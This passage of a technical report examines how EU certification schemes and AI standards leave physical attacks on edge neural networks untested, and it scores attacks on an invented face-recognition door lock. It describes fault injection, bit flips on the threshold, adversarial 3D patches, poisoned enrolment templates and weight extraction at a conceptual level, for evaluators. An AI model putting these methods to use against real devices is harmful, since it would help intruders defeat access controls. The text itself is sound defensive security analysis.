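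Weights also don't fit the scheme's definition of a critical security parameter, which is secret information the device uses to maintain its security, such as a password or a key. A developer could still encrypt the weights with a key that the root of trust protects. The laboratory would then test how well the device protects that key, but not what happens after the device decrypts the weights and starts the network.

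SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, adapts Common Criteria to connected devices and has five levels. PSA Certified lists SESIP profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for similar products, for its own Levels 2 to 4. Under SESIP, a developer can claim resistance to physical attack, which a laboratory then tests. An accelerator maker who uses SESIP without a PSA profile could choose to try to include the inference software in the evaluated platform, so that the certificate would cover more than the root of trust.

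### Rules that test the model

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Deliberately causing a glitch to change a network's output seems to fit. The paragraph also lists problems that providers must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Physical attacks aren't listed separately, although a confidentiality attack could be physical.

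The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A speech-command recogniser in a household appliance would normally not be covered. Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but AI in regulated products must often be assessed by an outside body.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

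Companies can demonstrate compliance with an EU law by following a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has officially recognised for that purpose. EN 18282, the standard intended for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, is still a draft (CEN-CENELEC, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026. Comments on the edition published in Germany (DIN, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026) closed on 15 July, and the final text may differ from the draft.

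The draft has separate sections on testing a system's resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. It also has sections on red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, and on what testers may assume the attacker knows. No section heading mentions fault injection, side channels or hardware.

Its definitions leave more room for physical attacks. CEN-CENELEC define model evasion as an attack that can "alter correct behaviour of an AI system on specific input or classes of inputs", without requiring the attacker to change the input. The LATCH attack, in which a fault inside the network makes it report a chosen class, would fit this definition. A glitch that reduces the network to guessing might not, because it causes wrong answers for inputs in general.

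The definition of a confidentiality attack includes the extraction of model parameters, so a provider can treat the weights as an asset. But according to a note to the definition, these attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". It is debatable whether this covers a chip's electromagnetic emissions. An assessor could call them an observable output of the device, but the draft's examples, such as model inversion and membership inference, usually work with the model's answers.

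The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and defines it as cybersecurity that isn't specific to AI. This makes it unclear whether bit-flip attacks count as conventional. The laser and the flash memory are the same as in an attack on a cryptographic key, which suggests that they do. But the attacker uses the network's gradients to choose which bits to flip, and the damage depends on how the developer trained the network, which suggests that the attack is specific to AI. A provider who treats the attack as conventional might rely on the chip's certificate, even if that certificate excludes the application.

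The European standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. The standard applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones, and ETSI's members have until 30 September 2026 to publish it nationally. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Developers must also test models before release and should use independent security testers.

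The standard has no specific provision on fault injection or side channels. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which excludes a voltage glitch. A developer could count the result of a glitch as a system failure, but the standard does not explicitly require or recommend testing for glitches.

The standard gives more attention to weights, and requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. A developer could claim to meet this requirement by encrypting the weights in storage, with or without masking the calculations against power analysis. The standard also requires limits on attacks through interfaces that the developer offers to outsiders, such as a cap on the number of queries. These limits are useful for a cloud service, but an attacker who measures the power consumption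 of their own device doesn't depend on such an interface.

Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that others can verify them. A manufacturer can use the hashes to detect an altered model before installing it, but this requirement doesn't oblige the finished device to check its weights while running.

The US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a taxonomy that ETSI lists among its references. It groups attacks on models mainly into evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. NIST also mentions physical attacks that extract a model using electromagnetic measurements or Rowhammer. The taxonomy gives developers and evaluators a common vocabulary but doesn't require them to run any tests.

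### Rules that cover both only in general terms

ETSI considered physical attacks on AI hardware well before it adopted the baseline standard. Its 2022 report *The role of hardware in security of AI* notes that attackers could inject faults through the circuits that adjust an accelerator's voltage and clock to save power. It describes secure hardware as one of the main defenses against side-channel attacks. It also says it is essential to estimate the attacker's effort numerically, because some hardware attacks take so much effort that few people could carry them out. The report sets no binding requirements, and the baseline standard doesn't list it as a reference.

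A newer specification, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), is more concrete. It covers platforms in data centres and edge computing. Embedded devices "may also refer" to it, with adaptations for their limited resources, so it doesn't bind microcontroller makers. Platforms must have secure boot, and the manufacturer must disable debug ports such as JTAG after production. These two requirements would block some of the easiest ways to access the model.

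The platform "should" be able to check the model's integrity before inference, but this is not required. Such a check would detect an altered file but not a later electromagnetic pulse or the laser attack on flash.

The specification also recommends monitoring accelerators for unusual temperature or power use, so the platform can slow them down or move work elsewhere. This could help with overheating or failing hardware, but a glitch may be far too short to appear in such measurements.

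Another recommendation is to tie decryption to a particular accelerator, so that a copied model file is useless on other hardware. ETSI describes this as very useful at the edge, where the company that supplies the model may not control the device. But an attacker who has the right device can still measure its emissions after it decrypts the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that has a data connection, including many edge devices that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have to assess their product's risks and, where relevant, protect the confidentiality and integrity of its data and programs. This includes a neural network's weights, which are data, although the Act doesn't mention them. The Act doesn't specify which faults manufacturers have to test for, and for most products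 it lets them assess their own compliance.

A product's type determines whether it falls into a stricter category. For example, a maker of tamper-resistant microcontrollers needs an outside assessment or a suitable certificate. The maker of a camera that runs a neural network on an ordinary chip may need neither, although the camera's network may be a more attractive target for attackers.

A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A single risk assessment could therefore cover both adversarial examples and physical attacks. For now, it is largely up to the manufacturer to decide whether an attack on the running network is a relevant risk.

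### The attacks that fall between the schemes

The table compares two certification schemes with the two AI standards. "Required" means that under the scheme, the developer or laboratory must address the attack where it is relevant to the product. "Possible" means that a developer could include the attack by listing the right asset or by reading general wording broadly. The entries are interpretations of the schemes' wording. The EUCC entries are for a smartcard or similar product at AVA_VAN.5, and the PSA Certified entries are for Level 3 or higher.

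| Attack | EUCC | PSA Certified | Draft EN 18282 | ETSI baseline standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Possible | Not addressed | Required | Required |
| Poisoned training data | Not addressed | Not addressed | Required | Required |
| Copying the model through queries | Possible | Not addressed | Required | Required |
| Fault that bypasses secure boot | Required | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed |
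| Recovering a key from power use | Required | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Fault that changes the network's answer during inference | Possible | Not addressed | Possible | Possible |
| Recovering weights from power use | Possible | Not addressed | Possible | Possible |

No scheme in the table requires a test of faults during inference or of weight recovery from power use, so combining a chip certificate with an AI standard doesn't close the gap. For example, a face recognition lock might use a PSA Certified Level 3 chip and a model that has passed adversarial testing. The laboratory has tried to glitch the chip's start-up code, and the AI tester has tried to fool the model with altered images, but neither was required to try a glitch while the network was running.

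The gap matters less if an attacker can't get near the device or if a wrong answer does little harm. In those cases, a manufacturer could reasonably decide not to pay for laser tests. But a certificate or a declaration of conformity may not show whether the manufacturer made that decision or never considered the attack.

### Whether a well-written security target would be enough

The EU arguably doesn't need a new scheme, because Common Criteria already allows a developer to list a network's weights and answers as assets. The laboratories have the equipment and are used to testing against attackers who own the device. If the network runs on a certified chip, the extra evaluation might take one to three person-months, based on ENISA's estimate for products of this kind. An industry group could write a shared template for neural network devices, so that developers wouldn't have to choose the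 assets alone.

This is a good argument for keeping the existing institutions, but besides adding two assets, the security target would have to define how much damage counts as a successful attack. A key is either secret or it isn't, whereas a fault may lower a network's accuracy from 92% to 85%, or cause an error for only one person's face. If the security target simply requires correct answers, the network fails even without an attack, because it also makes mistakes on normal inputs. A workable requirement would limit the additional errors an attacker can cause, and separately address errors that open the lock.

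The laboratory would also need machine learning skills. The smartcard guidance lists hardware manipulation, software attacks, cryptography, fault injection, side-channel analysis and reverse engineering as examples of relevant expertise, but not machine learning. A fault-injection expert who didn't know how to search for damaging bits might fire thousands of pulses at unimportant weights and report that the network is robust.

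CEA-Leti has gone further than any other research institute in joining the two fields. It presented its laser attacks on neural networks running on microcontrollers as groundwork for certification under rules such as the AI Act, arguing that "you can't certify without first evaluating". An evaluation protocol based on this work could test both the network's accuracy and the secrecy of its weights in one campaign. But the institute's 2024 announcement describes research towards such protocols for one family of microcontrollers with flash memory, not a finished certification method.

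Updates also complicate certification, because a laboratory evaluates a particular version of a product and manufacturers may retrain their models much more often than they redesign their chips. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. Even retraining the same architecture on the same data can affect a model's robustness to bit-flip attacks, as Hector and colleagues found with VGG-11.

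Repeating a full laser campaign after every update would be impractical for most manufacturers. For certification, a laboratory could instead measure which faults are possible on the chip and how the runtime library responds to them. After each update, the developer would use this fault model to check the new weights in software. The laboratory would repeat the physical tests only if the chip, the library or the memory layout had changed. In the laser experiments by Dumont and colleagues, simulated accuracy closely matched measured accuracy, which suggests that this approach could work for faults in weights. It would be harder for closed accelerators, where nobody outside the manufacturer knows the fault model.

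## A worked assessment of one edge device

This section uses an invented door lock to show how an evaluator could apply the tests described so far. A camera beside the door photographs the visitor, a neural network on a microcontroller compares the face with those of the residents, and a motor opens the lock if one matches. An external flash chip holds the weights, and a small accelerator does most of the arithmetic. A depth sensor helps reject flat pictures. Residents add new faces through a phone app and can type a PIN if recognition fails.

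Two STMicroelectronics pages describe similar products. *Secure entry systems using id3 face recognition with liveness detection* describes an entry system that recognises faces on a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator and uses a depth sensor to check that the face is real. *How to personalize smart home with familiar face identification* describes a smart lock that matches faces on the device and enrols them through an app.

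The network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. When a resident enrols, the lock stores their vector as a template. It later compares each visitor's vector with the templates. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, give the usual rule. For a visitor a, a resident b and a network f, the lock opens if

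$$\frac{\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}>\delta$$

The left side is the similarity of the two vectors, which is at most 1, and δ is a threshold. Suppose δ is 0.60, and a resident usually scores about 0.80 and a stranger about 0.15. To get in, a stranger can raise their similarity score, lower the threshold, replace a template or make the processor skip the comparison. An adversarial pattern worn in front of the camera only raises the score.

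The threshold is a good target for an attacker because this single number affects every decision. If the lock stores it as a signed byte with a scale of 0.01, 0.60 becomes 60, or 00111100 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives −68, so the threshold becomes −0.68 and the lock admits the stranger with a similarity of 0.15. A search for damaging bits that covers only the network's weights would miss this attack.

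### Assets, attackers and tests

The lock's four assets are its decision, the weights, the residents' face data and the firmware. For the decision, the evaluator has to measure separately how often the lock opens for a stranger and how often it stays closed for a resident. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) similarly distinguishes impersonation, in which the attacker passes as a particular person, from dodging, in which the attacker only avoids recognition.

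Dodging recognition tends to be easier than impersonating someone. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment with printed eyeglass frames that succeeded in up to 97% of dodging attempts and 75% of impersonation attempts. A stranger who wants to open the lock has to impersonate a resident, so a dodging rate is a poor measure of the risk of a break-in. The same applies to the printed forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), which helps the wearer evade recognition. Its designers also used the model's similarity scores to create it, and a visitor can't see these scores on a lock that only opens or stays shut.

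The assessment considers three attackers. The visitor has a few minutes at the door and can't open the lock's housing. The owner has bought an identical lock and can examine it on a bench for as long as they like. The remote attacker can run code on the part of the lock that handles its Wi-Fi connection. This last assumption is similar to one in PSA Certified (2024), whose evaluators assume that an attacker can find a way to run code in a chip's less protected area, because the software there is so large and complex.

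Suppose an earlier, input-only evaluation changed each pixel in photographs of strangers by up to 8/255, without using the network's weights, and the lock accepted 2% of the altered photographs. For each asset and attacker, the table shows what the evaluator should test and what the earlier evaluation would have reported.

| Asset | Attacker | What to test | Result of the input-only evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
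| Decision | Visitor | Photographs, masks and printed adversarial patterns | 2%, but for altered pixels instead of worn objects |
| Decision | Owner | Faults in the comparison, the threshold and the network | Still 2%, because the test causes no faults |
| Decision | Remote attacker | Whether code in the Wi-Fi part can change the threshold or start the motor | Still 2%, because the test uses the original program |
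| Weights | Visitor | Whether the display or response time reveals similarity scores | No result for leaks |
| Weights | Owner | Reading the flash chip, and measuring power use and emissions | 2%, which no longer applies once the owner has the weights |
| Weights | Remote attacker | Reading the weights from memory or from an update | 2%, which no longer applies once the attacker has the weights |
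| Face data | Visitor | Enrolling as a guest while wearing a trigger | Still 2%, because nobody in the test enrolled with a trigger |
| Face data | Owner | Recovering templates from a used or stolen lock | No result |
| Face data | Remote attacker | Copying, adding or replacing templates | Still 2%, because the test uses the original templates |
| Firmware | Visitor | Ports within reach from outside | No result |
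| Firmware | Owner | Debug ports, and faults during secure boot | No result |
| Firmware | Remote attacker | False, altered or outdated updates | No result |

Rowhammer is missing from the table because this lock has no DRAM. The evaluator should record such reasons so that a reader can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

The pixel test fits an attacker who has opened the lock and can feed altered images into the connection between camera and processor. It fits a visitor less well, because a visitor can't set the value of each pixel. *Cybersecurity* (2022) lists this kind of image injection among the known attacks on biometric systems, along with fake faces or fingerprints, manipulated similarity scores, altered templates and an overridden final decision. An evaluator can use the list to check the matrix for gaps.

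Enrolment needs its own test because a single bad template can let in many people. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which someone adds one poisoned example to the stored faces, after which anyone wearing the matching trigger can pass as that person. The paper reports tests on six face recognition models, five commercial services and three connected devices. If the residents enrol a cleaner on the invented lock for one afternoon, the cleaner could wear the trigger during enrolment. The evaluator should also check that deleting the cleaner's entry removes the template.

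A fault can cause a similar problem if it makes the network produce almost the same vector for every face. The lock may then stop recognising residents who enrolled before the fault. If they enrol again, their new templates will match everyone, including strangers. Testing only the old templates would miss this because the lock would stay closed, so the test after a fault should include a new enrolment.

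To assess the risk from a remote attacker, the assessor first tests the separation between the Wi-Fi software and the motor control. If the attacker's code can start the motor, they don't need to deceive the neural network.

An attacker can also bypass the network through the PIN. *Please enter your PIN* (2019) describes how an attacker can force a phone's owner to use their passcode, for example by failing the face check five times beforehand. If the invented lock has a similar limit, an attacker could do the same at the door and film the resident typing the PIN. Testing the network with adversarial examples or faults would not reveal this weakness.

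### How attack potential works

The matrix shows which attacks are possible but not how hard they are. Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes. The severity scores that Huckelberry and colleagues gave to attacks on small devices also take into account the harm an attack does.

ENISA's smartcard guidance awards points for five factors, scoring each once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means carrying it out on another unit, which ENISA assumes a different person does with step-by-step instructions from the first attacker. ENISA treats this as the worst case, since rival criminals may not share their methods.

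| Factor | Points for finding the attack / repeating it |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 units 0/0, fewer than 30 units 1/2, fewer than 100 units 2/4, more than 100 units 3/6 |
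| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke equipment 7/8 |

The table leaves out a few rare levels, including the one for attacks too impractical to be useful. A proficient attacker can follow a manual and adjust settings, while an expert can turn a newly published paper into a working attack. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 usually counts as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised and above that as bespoke. Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic equipment costing about €30,000 to inject faults, which would count as specialised.

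Another factor adds points if the attack needs special test units that ordinary buyers can't easily get. The invented lock uses a common microcontroller, and anyone can buy a development board for it, so this factor adds no points.

The rating depends on the total points for the easiest successful attack. A product gets no rating if that total is 15 or less. With 16 to 20 points, it resists attackers with basic potential. The next levels are enhanced-basic (21 to 24), moderate (25 to 30) and high (31 or more).

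### Scoring a printed pattern and a fault

In the first attack, a stranger wears a printed adversarial pattern. The depth sensor can detect a flat print, so the attacker needs a three-dimensional one. Yang and colleagues made coloured 3D-printed patches that cover part of the attacker's face and imitate features of the victim's. They tested them on two phones and two access control systems. The patches passed in 23 out of 50 trials on one of the four devices, and in 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 trials on the other three. Each trial used a different pair of attacker and victim.

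In the second attack, an attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse while the lock's processor compares the similarity with the threshold. If the processor skips the branch that keeps the door closed, the lock opens for any face. In the closest experiment, Malik and colleagues used a clock glitch to make a digit classifier miss the chosen class in 80% to 87% of attempts. The lock compares one number with a threshold instead of choosing among classes, so the attack's success rate could be quite different.

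The next table gives estimated scores for the invented lock. The fault scores follow PSA Certified's worked example of a glitch that bypasses secure boot and must be repeated on every unit.

| Factor | Printed pattern, finding | Printed pattern, repeating | Fault, finding | Fault, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
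| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 units: 0 | Under 10 units: 0 | Under 10 units: 0 | Under 10 units: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 9 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **20** |

Repeating the pattern attack on a new victim takes up to a week because the attacker needs a photograph of that person and must calculate and print a new patch. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that physical attacks on face recognition often require this kind of work for each identity. The fault attack works with any face, but the attacker has to reposition the coil and find the right moment again on each lock.

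Both attacks fall in the range from 16 to 20, so by this measure they take similar effort, although an AI security test would normally include only the pattern. In a PSA Certified evaluation at Level 3, laboratories consider attacks that score up to 20. A fault like this one would just fall within that limit if the scheme covered the neural network.

Small changes in judgement can reverse the ranking of the fault and the pattern. ENISA lists equipment for electrical glitches as standard, while PSA Certified classes the equipment in its glitch example as specialised. If the attacker used a voltage glitch and the evaluator followed ENISA's list, the fault would score 16 instead of 20, one point below the pattern. An evaluator should therefore publish the points for each factor as well as the total.

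A voltage glitch may also be harder to cause in a finished product than on a test board, because circuit boards often have capacitors that keep the supply voltage steady. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* points out that these capacitors don't block electromagnetic pulses.

### Where the smartcard tables fit badly

ENISA wrote these tables for smartcards, which an attacker can steal and take to a laboratory. The guidance assumes that the attacker has the product and unlimited time to analyse or modify it. It replaces an older factor, the attacker's window of opportunity, with the number of units needed. But the time available matters a great deal for a lock on someone else's front door.

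This makes the fault attack look easier than it is. The attacker can practise at home on their own lock, but then has to open the target lock's housing and fire pulses while standing outside the house. The printed pattern takes days to prepare, but the attacker only has to stand in front of the camera for a few seconds. If the manufacturer puts the processor on the inner side of the door, an attacker outside may not be able to reach it. The evaluator should therefore report the time needed at the door, even though the tables don't include it.

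The tables also have no separate factor for the success rate. A pattern that works for 30% of victims could get the same score as one that works for 70%. For a burglar who wants to enter one particular house, this difference may matter more than the price of the equipment.

When an attack combines several steps, PSA Certified tells evaluators to reassess each factor for the whole attack instead of adding up the steps' totals. For example, two steps of two days each take four days, which is still less than a week, so finding the combined attack scores 2 points for time, not 4.

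The owner could first copy unencrypted weights from the flash chip and then use them to calculate the pattern. Reading the chip adds perhaps a day and needs only standard equipment, so the combined attack still scores 17. But knowing the weights can make the pattern much more effective. In digital tests on 400 pairs of faces, Yang and colleagues compared attacks on a model they knew with attacks on an unknown commercial service.

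| Pattern | Known model | Unknown service |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, around the eyes | 99% to 100% | 11% to 16% |
| Three-dimensional, around the eyes | 97% to 99% | 52% to 54% |
| Three-dimensional, eyes and nose | 100% | 87% to 89% |

Each range covers three models. The flat patterns in the table come from the stronger of the two flat methods tested in the paper, and the three-dimensional ones come from the paper's own method. Stolen weights help most with flat patterns, which the lock's depth sensor may reject. They help less with three-dimensional patterns that also cover the nose, because these patterns often work without stolen weights. Attacks are also easier in digital tests than with a printed patch worn in front of a real camera.

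### Whether physical attacks are worth testing

A manufacturer could object that nobody will attack the lock in this way, because injecting a fault requires skill, equipment and access to the device, and the attacker has to repeat it at every door. A burglar could instead force the door with a crowbar or film a resident typing the PIN.

There are also simpler ways to deceive face recognition. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) notes that an attacker can easily get a picture of a legitimate user, and that systems without a check for fake faces are at clear risk. According to *Security Hardening of Facial Recognition Systems* (Grd, Tomičić and Cindori, 2021), a printed photograph may be enough to open a smart lock. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites research in which modern systems proved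 highly vulnerable to a face printed on a T-shirt. If the invented lock has no depth sensor, one of these attacks would probably open it long before anyone tried to inject a fault.

A public contest supports the objection too. In August 2024, the computer maker Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from its new RP2350 microcontroller. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. One winner said the work took months and involved many dead ends.

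But all locks of the same model share their weights, so the owner can extract them once from their own unit, away from the victim's door, then use them against other people's locks or pass them on to attackers who have no hardware skills. Under the smartcard guidance, repeating an attack normally adds no points if the attacker has obtained a secret that all units share. In PSA Certified's examples, a start-up glitch scores 20 if the attacker has to repeat it on each unit, but 13 if it reveals a shared secret.

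Unlike a shared key, which may open every unit immediately, the weights only help the attacker make a pattern, which still has to suit the attacker, the victim and the camera. When rating the lock, the evaluator should therefore give points for making and wearing the new pattern, even if nobody has to extract the weights again.

Some equipment has also become much cheaper. One of the contest winners built a laser fault-injection system, and systems like it now cost less than €1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). By price alone, this would move a laser attack from specialised to standard equipment and lower its score by 4 points. The attacker still needs the skill to build and use the system. Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimates of the cost of laser attacks, the difficulty of causing several faults and the effectiveness of its own glitch detectors.

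An attacker may be able to use even very expensive equipment. The security company IOActive read data from the RP2350's permanent memory with a focused ion beam, an instrument for examining and modifying chips. IOActive (2025) puts the instrument's price at several hundred thousand dollars but notes that people can rent time on one at a university laboratory.

For the invented lock, the objection is convincing for a fault attack on an ordinary front door, because a crowbar is quicker. It is less convincing for a room where an intruder wants to leave no trace, because a fault may leave no visible damage. It fails for weight extraction, because the attacker can extract the weights in private and use them many times.

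More generally, the objection holds for devices that outsiders can neither buy nor approach, such as a custom inspection camera in a guarded factory. It also holds where a wrong answer does little harm, as in a toy that recognises a few spoken commands. If the manufacturer uses an unmodified public model, testing whether someone can extract its weights is pointless, and the evaluator should just report the white-box score. Hardware tests are most worthwhile for products that many people can buy, that share the same private weights, and that control access, money or safety.

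### What the assessment report should contain

The finished report should make clear which attacks the evaluator tried, how hard they tried and which product version the results apply to. For the lock, it could contain the following.

| Part of the report | Example for the lock |
|---|---|
| Product version | Chip revision, compiler version, firmware version, and a hash of the weights |
| Attackers excluded | Nobody with a focused ion beam, because the lock protects ordinary homes |
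| Input budget | Size and position of the printed patterns, and number of attempts per person |
| Fault budget | Methods used, number of pulses, positions covered, and number of units tested |
| Measurement budget | Number of power and emission traces, and whether the evaluator chose the inputs |
| Evaluator's advantages | Timing signals, source code or special test units that an attacker wouldn't have |
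| Results | Strangers accepted and residents rejected, each as a curve against the size of the attack |
| Effort | Attack potential for each factor, plus the time needed at the door |
| Combined attacks | Every combination tried, including those that failed |
| Reasons to retest | New weights or threshold, new compiler or library, new chip revision |

One curve could show the share of strangers accepted after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 bit flips, with an error range for every point, including points where no attack succeeded.

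Combined attacks need their own tests because two attacks that fail separately can succeed together. Suppose the best printed pattern gives a stranger a similarity of 0.50, below the threshold of 0.60, and the only possible fault lowers the stored threshold to 0.44 by clearing the bit worth 16. With the fault alone, the lock still rejects a stranger without the pattern, who scores 0.15. The lock therefore passes both tests, but it opens for a stranger who uses the pattern and the fault together, because 0.50 is above 0.44.

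When the weights change, the evaluator should repeat the input tests and the software search for damaging bits, but may not have to repeat the laboratory tests.

A new compiler version can create a weakness even if the source code stays the same. In one of the winning attacks on the RP2350, skipping either of two instructions bypassed a protection. Raspberry Pi attributes this to an unlucky arrangement of instructions by the compiler. The code that accepted the command had protection against faults, but the function that carried it out relied on its input being safe. For the lock, the evaluator should therefore test the compiled firmware that the manufacturer will ship, and at least check the instructions around the comparison after each compiler update.

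Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a chip revision, A4, that blocks several of the fault attacks but not the one that uses an ion beam. Raspberry Pi also planned to use about 30,000 chips of an intermediate revision in its own boards. Two locks with the same product name could therefore contain chips with different weaknesses, so the report has to state the exact revision and the lock manufacturer has to track which revision is in each unit.

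The scores can become outdated even if the lock stays the same. ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists as tools become cheaper and easier to get. After a date set by the certification bodies, its guidance also stops awarding points for developing a new type of attack. The report should therefore date each score, and the manufacturer should have the score reviewed when someone publishes a cheaper attack on the same chip.
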